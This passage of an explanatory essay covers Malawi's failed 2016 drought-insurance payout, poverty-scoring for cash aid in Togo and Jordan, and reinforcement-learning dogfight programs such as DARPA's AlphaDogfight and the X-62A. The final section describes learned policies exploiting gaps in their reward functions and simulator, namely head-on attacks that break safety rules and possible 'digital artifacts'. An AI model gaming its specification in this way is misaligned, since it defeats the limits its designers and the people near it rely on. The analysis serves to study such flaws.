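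The president declared a state of emergency the same month. In May the national assessment committee, which included UN agencies, found that 6.5 million people would need food aid over the coming year, and later raised the figure to 6.7 million. The model's exact count was 20,594, all in two central districts, while the committee found the worst damage in the south.

The two counts measure slightly different things. The committee counted people who would lack food for any reason, including the previous year's floods and drought and the rising price of maize. Africa RiskView was meant to estimate only the effect of one season's poor rainfall, so even a very good version would probably have given a lower number. But that can hardly explain why the committee's count was more than 300 times the model's.

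ARC visited three districts and then commissioned researchers at Lilongwe University of Agriculture and Natural Resources to survey farmers, first in five districts and later across the country. The model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to mature. Reeves understood from the researchers that about 60 percent of the maize planted was a hybrid that matures in only 90 days. When ARC corrected the setting, the estimate rose from 20,594 people to about two million, above the threshold. African Risk Capacity (2016) announced a payout of about $8.1 million on 14 November. These figures are consistent with the contract, under which a payout of $8.1 million implies a modelled cost of about $88.6 million, or 2.1 million people at $42 each.

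The money arrived in January 2017, but Malawi had planned to receive any payout in May 2016 and start distributing food by August. The government instead proposed to spend $2.4 million on cash transfers and $2.6 million on pulses, and to use the remaining $3.1 million to refill its grain reserve. The government and the UN had estimated the full cost of the response at $395 million, so the payout covered about 2 percent.

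The maize's share of the error is less certain than ARC's announcement suggests. The survey found that farmers had shifted to faster-maturing varieties, but it also found low yields in fast and slow maize alike. e-Pact adds that the model already used a composite of three common types, including hybrid maize, which would have narrowed the gap between the modelled crop and what farmers grew. Just over half of the farmers surveyed said heat had made the dry spells worse, and the model did not account for temperature. According to Reeves, an earlier ARC analysis found that changing the maize raised the model's estimate of the number of people affected, but not by enough to trigger a payout. The benchmark also understated the drought, because most of the previous five years had been dry and so only two districts fell below "normal".

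In a private presentation that Reeves quotes, ARC called the season a "perfect storm" in which every inaccuracy erred in the same direction. The evaluators judged that the maize setting contributed significantly to the failure but could not confirm that it explained all of it. The correction shows that the payout was very sensitive to the growing period, but not that the corrected model described the drought well.

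### Who chose the maize

ARC's announcement attributes the setting to Malawi. It says that each country's model is customized "for and by" that country in close consultation with ARC Ltd, and that the model performed as expected given the parameters. Reeves writes that ARC and the government agreed on the assumption.

The evaluators' interviews support Reeves's version. Officials in several ministries blamed the technical working group, a panel of Malawian experts that customized the model with ARC's help. One member accepted that the group was responsible for every choice of indicator. But the evaluators also found that the model was so complex that ARC's specialists did much of the data work behind the scenes. The evaluators thought the process had taken too little advice from agronomists and others who knew what was in the fields.

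Accounts of how the purchase was approved also differ. Some members of the working group said they had found only a 60 percent correlation between the satellite rainfall data and weather station readings, and would have advised against buying a policy that year but had no chance to do so. Others recalled the group reaching a consensus before senior civil servants met and decided to buy, and accused the doubters of avoiding blame. The evaluators suspected that the decision was political in any case, because the government had to budget for the premium well before that year's customization was finished.

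None of these accounts identifies who first proposed the long-season maize. The evaluators concluded that ARC and the government shared responsibility, which seems right because Malawi's experts accepted the setting and ARC built a contract on it. In the terms used earlier, the commissioner helped the designer write the specification, and both held the same false assumption.

The government had the information to correct the mistake. It expected a dry El Niño year, so it advised farmers to plant fast-maturing maize, and by e-Pact's count it gave hybrid seed to about 1.8 million people. Meanwhile, another part of the government was insuring the old crop. According to Reeves, ARC said that data showing the change were not available when the parties set up the model. National survey data may well have been missing, but someone at the agriculture ministry could have told them what seed it was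 distributing.

In its interim analysis, ARC also suggested that the error may have come from fitting the model to past droughts instead of current farming. ARC had helped persuade Malawian officials to buy the insurance by showing them that the model would have paid out in earlier rainfall shocks. But a model with outdated maize can do well on droughts from the years when farmers still grew that maize, so this test could not reveal that the crop had changed.

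### ActionAid's criticism and ARC's reply

ActionAid concluded that insurance was the wrong tool. Reeves called Africa RiskView a "black box" that most people affected by its decisions could not examine. ARC had no planned procedure for reviewing a missed drought and no reserve fund to pay for one. Reeves also cited a cost-benefit study that ARC had requested from the economists Clarke and Hill. It found that insurance is a poor way to pay for losses that recur every five years or more often, and that governments would do better with a regular budget for them. Malawi had insured against that kind of drought. The officials and experts Reeves interviewed said they would rather spend the premium on measures such as irrigation, cash support for poor families or a contingency fund.

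African Risk Capacity replied that ActionAid had drawn general conclusions from one season in one country. After the 2014 Sahel drought, ARC had paid $26.3 million to Senegal, Niger and Mauritania, which had paid $8 million in premiums. The model's results had closely matched events there. Many governments run deficits and cannot keep savings untouched until a drought comes. Because drought rarely strikes all of Africa at once, pooling the risk cuts the cost of insurance by about half. ARC added that it had never claimed to cover the whole cost of a disaster.

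ActionAid makes a stronger case that the insurance failed in Malawi than that a contingency fund would have worked better. A fund holding only that year's $4.7 million would have had less money than the $8.1 million Malawi eventually received, though Malawi could have spent it in May. Reeves's claim that the country made an economic loss depends on late aid being worth much less than early aid. That is plausible, but he does not calculate the difference.

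ARC said the model "performed as it was designed to." That is a claim about verification, and it is probably true, but it does not answer the complaint, because the design included the wrong crop. ARC also insisted that the payout was neither negotiated nor a gift, since the corrected index had triggered it. But the original policy had not triggered a payout. Months after the drought, ARC Ltd's members (the insured governments and the company's British and German backers) had to approve a change to the contract before Malawi could be paid. They approved it unanimously. Malawi got its money because people were willing to reconsider, and Reeves reports that the German government was publicly adamant that this should not become a precedent.

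### Later droughts and missed triggers

After the dispute, ARC said it was taking extra steps with each country to verify the inputs before completing a model. Its specialists also decided that the model should account for temperature and the timing of dry spells. Malawi did not renew its policy for the following season and did not return for some years. When it did, it got the regional cover its officials had wanted. The Royal Gazette's *Malawi benefits from payout for African risks* (2022) reports that the government had bought four policies for different parts of the country, and that ARC Ltd expected to pay more than $14.2 million that June. COVER's *The African Risk Capacity Group and the African Development Bank* puts the modelled number of people affected at about 6.4 million and says the model detected widespread sowing failure in the south and centre.

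InsuranceNewsNet's *African Development Bank Group and African Risk Capacity Group* reported a further $11.2 million in payouts after the El Niño drought of 2023/24. Atlas Magazine's *Drought in Malawi* (2025) put the total for the 2024/25 season at only $3.38 million, although the model had estimated that up to nine million people could be affected. These payouts show that the index now triggers in Malawi, but not how closely it follows the losses. Donors paid part of the premiums, so Malawi's return to the insurance is weak evidence that the government considers it worth the full price.

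About $311,000 of the 2025 money came from a separate advance policy. The standard policy pays at the end of the season, so it mainly responds after the harm has begun, according to Capacity4dev, a European Union website. A trigger based on a forecast or a mid-season reading can release money sooner, but it relies on less information. An early trigger would have helped Malawi in 2016, because even the lower mid-season estimate of two million was above the threshold. In another year, late rain might have saved the crop after an early trigger had already paid out.

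The fullest evidence on missed triggers comes from Ward, Hrdlickova and colleagues (2024), in *Independent Evaluation of the African Risk Capacity*, which Oxford Policy Management published in February 2025. They studied 19 payouts to 11 countries between 2020 and 2023. For the 16 drought payouts they could time, the median wait from the end of the season to payment was 116 days, against ARC's target of 30. The median was 68 days when they excluded countries where the model's estimates had not matched the losses. The sample includes only countries that received a payout in that period, so the figures omit any drought that the index missed and ARC never reconsidered.

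Malawi's experts and partners told the evaluators that the model had improved substantially, partly because ARC had divided the country into farming zones. Confidence was low in Mauritania, where officials had a paragraph added to their customization report saying that the country would do its own analysis and could appeal if the model disagreed. Ward and colleagues found that ARC's willingness to hear appeals had preserved trust but led some officials to believe payouts were negotiable. Heavy reliance on appeals would undermine the quick and predictable payment that governments buy the insurance for. The evaluators recommended a standard, faster procedure for mismatches and an outside review of whether the drought model is fit for purpose and whether some countries should use a different one.

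Fixing the index would not by itself get food to people sooner. The evaluators studied five ARC-funded responses in depth, and only one was faster than usual, by a month. Slow approval of spending plans and slow government procurement delayed the others, and some lists of poor households were out of date.

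## Cash aid in Togo and Jordan, and choosing recipients by a score

African Risk Capacity's index determines whether a country gets paid after a drought. Somebody then has to choose which families get help, and many governments use a poverty score, such as a proxy means test. Togo calculated its score from telephone records during the Covid-19 pandemic. Jordan calculates its score from 57 facts about each household that applies for a payment called Takaful. Economists measured the errors of Togo's score closely, but people have argued about Jordan's largely without such figures.

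### Building a score

The weights in a proxy means test come from a slow survey. In 2018 and 2019 Togo's statistics office spent about three hours with each of 6,171 households, asking about spending on more than 200 items, to find out how much each household consumed. The enumerators also noted things that take seconds to check, such as whether the family had a radio or a motorcycle. To predict the slow measurement from the quick ones, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, picked twelve traits and used ridge regression, which finds the weights $w$ that minimize

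$$\sum_i \Big(\log y_i - w_0 - \sum_j w_j x_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

Here $y_i$ is what household $i$ consumes and $x_{ij}$ is its value for trait $j$. The first part adds up the squared prediction errors. The second part penalizes large weights to keep the formula from fitting quirks of the surveyed families.

The twelve traits in Togo's formula explained only 48 percent of the variation in consumption, which is typical of national formulas of this kind, so some scores will be badly wrong. Each of the ten invented households below counts as poor if it consumes less than $1.50 per person a day, and the agency pays those whose predicted consumption is below the cut-off.

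| Household | Actual consumption | Predicted consumption | Cut-off $1.35 | Cut-off $1.65 | Cut-off $1.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (poor) | $0.90 | $1.00 | paid | paid | paid |
| B (poor) | $1.10 | $1.30 | paid | paid | paid |
| C (poor) | $1.20 | $1.90 | – | – | paid |
| D (poor) | $1.40 | $1.60 | – | paid | paid |
| E | $1.60 | $1.40 | – | paid | paid |
| F | $1.80 | $2.10 | – | – | – |
| G | $2.00 | $1.70 | – | – | paid |
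| H | $2.30 | $2.40 | – | – | – |
| I | $2.90 | $2.60 | – | – | – |
| J | $3.50 | $3.00 | – | – | – |
| **Exclusion errors** | | | 2 of 4 poor | 1 of 4 poor | 0 of 4 poor |
| **Inclusion errors** | | | 0 of 2 paid | 1 of 4 paid | 2 of 6 paid |

Household C owns an old truck for hauling water, and the formula counts the truck as a sign of wealth. Household E has a mud floor but receives money from a son abroad. The lowest cut-off produces no inclusion errors but leaves out half of the poor households. The highest includes every poor household, but it also includes E and G and triples the number of payments, so an agency with a fixed budget would have to cut each payment to a third. No cut-off can classify every household correctly, because C is poor but has a higher score than E and G, which are not. Correcting this would require a better formula or someone who knows that C uses the truck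 to haul water.

### Phone records in Togo

Togo launched its pandemic payments, called Novissi, in April 2020. It had no register of poor households, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth. The government therefore used the voter roll, on which people had stated their occupation, to identify and pay about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

Later that year the government and GiveDirectly, a charity that hands out cash, wanted to reach the rural poor. The government limited the programme to the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, which the researchers identified from a wealth map made with satellite images. There was enough money for 29 percent of the people who registered there, and the government chose them by their phone records. According to *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021), those selected received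 five monthly payments through their phones.

Togo's two phone companies gave the researchers the time, length and cell tower of each call, along with records of text messages, data use and mobile money. The researchers used these records to compute between 857 and 1,042 measures for each subscriber, such as the number of contacts, the amount of calling at night and the usual mobile money balance. In September 2020 the statistics office surveyed 8,915 subscribers by phone about their families and possessions. A machine-learning program then looked for patterns of phone use that went with poverty, and used them to score every subscriber on the network. Much of the information was geographical, and measures of where people made their calls did nearly as well alone (a correlation of 0.35 with poverty) as all the measures together (0.41).

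A phone survey is too short to measure consumption, so the researchers trained the program to predict the result of the twelve-trait formula, which is itself only an estimate of consumption. They simulated several ways of choosing the poorest 29 percent and counted how many of those people each would miss. They simulated a national programme as well as the rural one, using the 2018–2019 survey and actual consumption for the national one.

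| Way of choosing | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers, as in Lomé | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest occupations, meaning farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| **Phone records with machine learning** | **53%** | **50%** |
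| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | – | 40% |
| Twelve-trait formula | – | 37% |

The last three methods need a register of every household, which Togo lacked. Aiken and colleagues report that choosing by phone records reduced exclusion errors by 4 to 21 percent compared with choosing by area, and increased them by 9 to 35 percent compared with using a full registry. These are relative changes. The 21 percent is a fall from 67 to 53 percent in the rural programme, and the 4 percent is a fall from 52 to 50 percent in the national simulation. In that simulation, giving the money to farm workers would have done slightly better than machine learning.

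In the rural programme, the phone score was the best method available, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. The true figure may be worse, because the researchers judged the score against a formula instead of consumption. When they made the same substitution in the national simulation, every method looked more accurate. The registry's advantage is probably overstated too, because its formula was built and tested on the same survey, while a formula in real use would be older. Phone scores also become less accurate with age. When the model was about 18 months out of date, the share of recipients who were among the poorest fell by 10 to 14 percent, nearly as much as the method had gained over choosing by area.

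A trial on survey data in Afghanistan had similar results. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that the phone model there scored 0.68 for identifying the very poorest households, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of household assets scored 0.73.

### People without a score

The program could not score anyone who did not use a phone. In rural Togo, 71 percent of men but 33 percent of women said in 2018–2019 that they owned one. People could borrow a handset, but to be scored they needed their own SIM card with a history of use. About 27 percent of the registrations in late 2020 came from SIM cards that nobody had used to call or text between March and September. Aiken and colleagues suspect that some people had bought a card to register, and that some families had registered a second member on a spare card.

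Other people dropped out at registration, which required a voter card and enough literacy to fill in a form on a keypad. Only about 40 percent of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register, and 28 percent of those who tried never succeeded. The 53 percent in the table doesn't account for these losses, because the simulation assumes every subscriber registered. The study found that the score did not systematically exclude women or particular ethnic groups, but that finding covers only people who had a score. In the national survey, households that gave no phone number consumed $1.75 a day on average, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

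Novissi paid by phone, so it would have excluded people without access to a phone however recipients were chosen. The government accepted this exclusion when it chose phone payments to avoid face-to-face contact during the pandemic.

### Takaful's indicators

Jordan began with far more data. A national registry supplies the National Aid Fund (NAF), the state welfare agency, with records from 37 government agencies. Jordan removed its bread subsidy in 2018, and *Unified Cash Transfer Program* (Hickey and Steyn, 2024) describes the country's cash payments as part of a shift away from subsidies that everyone received. NAF launched Takaful, now officially called the Unified Cash Transfer programme, in May 2019 with the help of World Bank loans.

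*Automated Neglect* (2023), a report by the international campaigning organization Human Rights Watch, describes how NAF chooses recipients. NAF first checks that the applicant is a Jordanian citizen and that the household is below the official poverty line. A formula with 57 indicators then ranks the households that pass, and NAF pays from the poorest upwards until the places run out. NAF has never published the full list of indicators or their weights, which it told the researchers were "constantly changing", but it did describe the main indicators.

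| Indicator | Effect on the ranking | Human Rights Watch's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Under five years old: automatic refusal. Older: lower priority | Villagers need cars to fetch water and firewood |
| Business | Worth 3,000 dinars ($4,231) or more: automatic refusal. Smaller: counts towards income | The business may be failing or in debt |
| Electricity and water | Higher use lowers priority | Poor families have badly insulated homes and old appliances |
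| Household size | A larger family raises priority | Only Jordanian members count |
| Chronic illness | Raises priority | – |
| Woman as head of household | Raises priority | None; it calls this well founded |
| Declared income | Replaces the formula's estimate if it is higher | Some applicants overstate it to get the form accepted |

The last row contains the clearest fault. Applicants must also declare their living expenses, which NAF limits to about 20 percent more than declared income. It introduced the limit to stop false answers, after an audit found people reporting no income and high expenses. Abdelhameed, a father of two in Amman, earned 250 dinars a month at a coffee shop and had expenses of about 460, but he could have declared no more than 300. He understated his expenses so that the form would go through, and others overstated their income. A man who had lost his job at a pharmacy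 told the researchers that he had claimed to earn 300 dinars. The formula uses declared income when that is higher than its own estimate, so applicants who overstate their income may appear too well off for help.

People in al-Burbaita, a poor village, got around the car indicator by registering their cars in someone else's name. A local activist said that six or seven were registered to him. The owners may have ranked as poorer as a result.

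### How strong the evidence is, and the replies

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews, 45 of them with people who had applied for support, and read 395 posts and comments from two Facebook groups. These accounts are good evidence of how the form misrepresents people, but not of how often the formula ranks a poor household too high, because the researchers did not measure what refused and accepted households consumed. Most of those who blamed a car or a shop for their refusal were guessing, since NAF tells unsuccessful applicants only that they are "not among the poorest". NAF replied that about a quarter of Takaful's recipients own cars.

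Many households were refused because there were too few places, not because of the formula. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so more than 280,000 would have been turned away even if the formula had ranked every household correctly. Human Rights Watch's *Jordan Should Take Social Protection All the Way* (2023) puts the number of households below the poverty line that year at about 580,000.

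NAF said its formula measured several dimensions of poverty, and that no single indicator could exclude a household except a newer car or a business above the limit. The World Bank replied that Takaful was among the most redistributive and cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan, and part of a broader move towards social protection for everyone. It said that technology could help staff but not replace their dealings with people. It was also working with NAF to evaluate the formula and expected to release the results in July 2023.

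The World Bank's *Jordan National Aid Fund NAF Cash Transfer Program Fact Sheet* estimates that the payments cut poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021. This supports the claim that the money helps, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who was left out, because a programme can reduce poverty while missing many of the poorest. The Jordanian government also cited a World Bank simulation in which the formula approximated household poverty well. That is direct evidence about accuracy, but the simulation used answers from a household survey, in which nobody had to lower the expenses they reported to get a form accepted.

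The programme has since grown to 198,868 households and just over a million people, at a cost of 18.3 million dinars a month, or about 92 dinars per household, according to the Jordan Times' report on NAF's annual report for 2025. Alwakeel News' *الأطفال يشكلون أكثر من 40% من إجمالي المستفيدين من برامج المعونة* adds that NAF plans to finish merging its older monthly aid into the programme by the end of 2026. The World Bank is still funding reform and had disbursed $111 million of a $400 million programme, according to Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program*, while a new social registry due in 2025 had slipped to June 2026. In 2026 NAF's director said that the budget was comfortable and could meet every application, as Saraya News' *من 40 إلى 136 دينارا .. المعونة الوطنية توضح قيمة الدعم النقدي للأسر* reported. If so, the shortage of places that forced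 NAF to rank people in 2022 has eased, and the eligibility rules now matter more than how applicants are ranked.

### Appeals by refused households

An appeal is the main way for a household like C to explain what its truck is for. NAF received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022 and had 107 employees assigned to Takaful. Human Rights Watch calculated that each employee would have had to handle 934 appeals if they had all worked on nothing else. A call centre with 13 operators took almost 30,000 calls a month. In a 2020 survey by NAF and UNICEF, the UN children's agency, 67 percent of applicants did not know Takaful had a helpline.

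NAF said it had responded to 98 percent of grievances, and in its report for 2025 it claims to have dealt with all complaints. Neither figure measures how many decisions changed. One woman in Amman, whose husband had needed oxygen cylinders at home, appealed online and learned only that the refusal stood.

Appeals work best against wrong facts. A man who has sold his car can produce the papers, and NAF can correct the record and rank him again. NAF's home visits also correct wrong facts, including those that favour the applicant, as when a family that reported living in a tent turns out to have a flat. But an applicant who thinks the formula gives too much weight to electricity has no basis for an appeal while the weights are secret. Appeals also correct mostly exclusion errors, since a family that gets money by mistake has no reason to complain. If the number of places is fixed, each successful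 appeal takes a place from the lowest-ranked family on the list.

### Wrong scores and disputed goals

Better measurement can expose a statistical error, but a disagreement about the goal would remain even if every score were exact.

Togo's government first chose informal workers because the lockdown stopped them from working, and the rule was reasonable for that purpose. It became a bad rule when the aim changed to reaching the poorest people, because choosing informal workers was a worse way to find them than drawing lots.

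Jordan's way of counting household members also reflects the government's goals. Jordanian women cannot normally pass their citizenship to a foreign husband or to his children, so the formula counts most of these families as a single person. A better survey would not help them, because the formula already treats them as the government wants. The government can choose otherwise, as it did when it paid such families during one round of emergency aid in 2020.

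Debt is harder to classify. Suppose that household F in the table consumes $1.80 a day only because it buys food on credit. The formula excludes F at every cut-off, which is right if the programme exists to relieve low consumption today but may be wrong if it exists to stop families from becoming poorer. Takaful applicants report loan repayments on their form, but the limit on expenses keeps the most indebted families from reporting them in full. The formula also gives weight to chronic illness, but a wage earner's sudden illness can ruin a family before any of its other indicators change. Aiken and colleagues suggest that, after a disaster, a programme could instead learn to find the people whose consumption had fallen most, though somebody would have to choose that target.

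The choice also affects what a refusal means. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) reports that 62 percent of the households classed as not "ultra-poor" in the Afghan trial were still below the national poverty line. Turning those households away would not count as an error in a programme for the ultra-poor.

### Scoring compared with the alternatives

**Universal payment** removes exclusion by score, but it spreads the money thinly. Aiken and colleagues compared the options with a standard measure of welfare,

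$$U = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\sum_i (y_i + b_i)^{1-\rho}$$

where $b_i$ is the payment to person $i$. They set $\rho = 3$, which makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to someone who consumes half as much. With $4 million for 154,238 people, a universal payment would have been about $26 each. Every targeting method they compared did better, provided that it paid a sensible number of people. The conclusion depends on a fixed budget, and the measure gives no weight to the confusion and resentment that refusals cause.

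Defenders of universal payment dispute the fixed budget. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, argues that governments can raise or reallocate money to fund such payments. In Jordan, Human Rights Watch wants benefits for all children, old people and people with disabilities, rather than for everyone. It cites an estimate of 280 million dinars for the first year, rising to slightly over 2 percent of national income by 2035. The Unified Cash Transfer programme costs about 220 million a year at its 2025 rate, so a modest start looks affordable. But these benefits would also go to well-off families with children, and a poor working-age couple without children would get nothing.

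**Community selection** draws on what neighbours know, including debts and illnesses. In Burkina Faso, as described earlier, villagers' rankings had become more accurate than a formula after a year. The method was a poor fit for Togo in 2020, when the government was trying to prevent gatherings, and it would probably work less well in a large city, where people may not know their neighbours. Aiken and colleagues say that phone scores should supplement such methods, not replace them.

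**Official discretion** lets officials consider anything they notice, which is both useful and dangerous. During a video visit, a NAF interviewer asked one couple in Amman to show "something messy" as proof of need. Finance ministries like formulas partly because they make it harder for politicians to reward their friends. Yet nine of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed believed that connections decided who got Takaful. The researchers could not verify this, and the formula may well be free of favouritism, but applicants cannot check it because its weights are secret.

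The case for scoring was strong in Togo because the government had only weeks to act, no register, and only cruder rules as alternatives. The case is weaker in Jordan, which has had years to measure and publish how many poor households its formula misses.

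## Air combat by machine, and what a reward function leaves out

The scores in Togo and Jordan ranked families by formulas that people could, at least in principle, read. A program that learns to fly a fighter aircraft uses a different kind of score. Its designers write a reward function, a formula that gives the program points for what it does, and the program searches for a way of flying that earns the most points. The designers may not know what behavior their formula rewards until they watch the program fly.

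### How a program learns to fight

The method is reinforcement learning. The program begins with a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into movements of the controls. It flies a simulated fight and receives a number after every movement. It then adjusts the policy to make the movements that led to high totals more likely, and flies again, thousands or even billions of times. In symbols, it looks for the policy

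$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action and $r$ is the reward. The discount $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The simulator determines what each action leads to. Anything absent from both the reward and the simulator has no effect on the policy, just as a trait without a weight had no effect on a household's poverty score.

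*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Lockheed Martin built for a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in 2019 and 2020. The program moved the controls of a simulated F-16 fifty times a second. Each step of delay multiplied a reward's weight by 0.99, so a reward ten seconds away counted for less than 1 percent of an immediate one.

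The simulated gun fired no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever it held its opponent within a narrow cone in front of its nose, at a rate per second that depended on the distance $d$ in feet:

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Closer shots did more damage, and it made no difference whether the attacker was behind its opponent or in front of it. An aircraft lost if it ran out of health or dropped below 1,000 feet, the "hard deck".

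A beginner program almost never gets its opponent into the cone, so it would earn no points and learn nothing. With advice from fighter pilots, the team also rewarded intermediate steps, which is called reward shaping. It trained one policy to gain a good position, two to shoot, and then a selector to choose among them ten times a second.

| What the reward function counted | Effect | Position policy | Shooting policies |
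|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing at the opponent from behind its tail | Reward | yes | – |
| Gaining on the opponent from behind | Reward | yes | – |
| Pointing away from the opponent, wherever it is | Penalty | – | yes |
| Holding the opponent in the gun's cone | Reward | yes | yes |
| Being in the opponent's cone | Penalty | yes | yes |
| Flying close to the hard deck | Penalty | yes | yes |
| Coming closer than about 800 feet from behind | Penalty | yes | – |

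The shooting policies got no extra reward for being behind the opponent, and they learned to attack from every side, including head-on. Experts with flying and Air Force experience watched recordings while the team adjusted the rewards, so the team probably wanted these attacks. The reward had no term for strain on the airframe or the forces on a pilot's body. The penalty for coming too close was meant to stop the aircraft from overshooting its opponent, so it applied only to approaches from behind and not to a nose-to-nose pass at the same distance.

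Small changes in the reward weights changed how the program flew. In one shooting policy, the weight on the program's own shots rose from 2 at 2,900 feet to 4 at 1,000 feet. This policy took damaging close shots that could leave it open to a counter-attack. The other policy had a constant weight of 3 and tended to keep a firing position even when the damage was slight. The team also tried rewarding the selector for gunnery alone. Over 300 test fights, that version won 91 more than it lost, compared with 134 for the version used in the final, though their training also differed in other ways.

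The program also depended on a hidden assumption about hardware. On a different kind of graphics processor, the same network with the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about a millionth. Over many steps, at fifty a second, these differences grew, as the error in the Patriot's clock did, and sometimes turned a win into a loss. Pope and colleagues dealt with this by cutting off the extra decimal places.

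### Five fights against a human pilot

Eight teams entered the AlphaDogfight Trials and spent less than a year building their programs. At the final in August 2020, the programs fought opponents from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then one another, and the best four went on to a knockout round. Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed Martin for first place. Its program, Falco, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger" 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). The Center for Public Integrity reported that Banger never fired a shot. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's program also won 5–0 against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course.

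Aviation Week's *DARPA*, a report on the final, describes several ways the contest favoured the programs. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, so it could make full use of its precise control. Banger, who saw the fight through a virtual-reality headset, did not have to endure the forces of hard turns, but he also lacked the physical cues that a pilot normally has. Heron had trained Falco on at least four billion examples, against a league of 102 other programs. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who ran the project at DARPA, said that the AI could have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" of the simulation (The Next Web, 2020).

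Falco clearly outflew Banger in this simulator. Five fights against one pilot are too few to show how well Falco would do against pilots in general, and they provide almost no evidence of how it would do when radar and cameras give it an incomplete picture.

### Whether the head-on attacks were a flaw

To prevent collisions in training, American pilots must stay at least 500 feet apart and may not take gun shots from angles above 135 degrees, which rules out head-on attacks. The simulation did not include these limits, and Javorsek told Aviation Week that both the human's aircraft and the machine's "were violating routinely".

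The rules apply to training, not combat. Banger argued that they still shape what a pilot does, because he was uncomfortable flying where he might hit something, and the program exploited his reluctance. But he said that in a real fight against a single enemy, he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

The head-on attack was therefore a sound tactic under the contest's rules, but it would be a flaw in a program that flew practice fights against people. It is harder to judge whether the tactic would be sound in combat, because a contest win depended only on destroying the other aircraft first. Ben Bell, Falco's lead developer, said that when Falco and Lockheed Martin's program flew nose to nose, both did damage, and Falco won because it held its aim for fractions of a second longer. The contest scored a badly damaged winner the same as an undamaged one, but the damage would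 matter to an air force and to any pilot aboard.

In earlier rounds, Heron's programs hit the hard deck in almost half of their defensive fights. A program that hit it lost, so Heron concentrated on stopping this before the final. In the last fight, Banger went low to tempt Falco into the same mistake, and Falco avoided it. The contest gave Heron a reason to correct this fault, but no reason to train its program to stay 500 feet from the other aircraft.

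Designers can make the penalty for breaking a limit large enough to outweigh any success. Under the reward function in *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a program that destroys two opponents and then hits the boundary ends up with fewer points than it started with. This works for a boundary because the designers thought of it and could assign a number to hitting it.

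### Limits for a real aircraft

DARPA next moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A program can fly it while safety pilots on board stand ready to switch the program off. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, by then the project's manager, said the simulations had lacked rules to stop a program from exceeding the F-16's structural limits. Overt Defense's *First US Air Force AI Dogfights Focused On Safety, Confidence Building* (2024) reports that the team added these rules shortly before the live flights. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the program that won in the simulator had not yet learned the rules that keep pilots safe.

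The other limits came from flight testing. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by one of the companies involved, mentions "knock-it-off" criteria for stopping a fight, including a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet, ten times the height of the simulated hard deck. In December 2022, programs from two military projects flew the aircraft in 12 tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory credited the aircraft's safety trip system with letting engineers update a program from flight data and fly it again within hours.

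DARPA's project made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights (Kohler, 2024, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*), or roughly 5,000 lines per flight. The line count doesn't separate changes to the programs' tactics from changes that only connected the programs to the aircraft.

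In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The minimum distance in human training is 500 feet. Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to disengage the program during the dogfights. The results are classified, so the public evidence mostly concerns how safely the program flew, not how well it fought.

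Engineers have also put limits outside the program, in a filter that checks each command before it reaches the aircraft. One kind uses a control barrier function, a margin $h$ that is positive while the aircraft is safe, such as its distance from forbidden airspace. The filter accepts a command if

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant, and otherwise replaces it with a nearby command that meets this condition. The aircraft can use up its margin, but more and more slowly as the margin shrinks. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulated X-62A in which such a filter steered a controller trained by reinforcement learning away from another aircraft. A related filter flew on the real X-62A in September 2024 and passed all 14 of its tests, including some in which the pilot deliberately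 pushed against the limits, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026). A human was flying, so these tests support the filter but not its use with a combat program.

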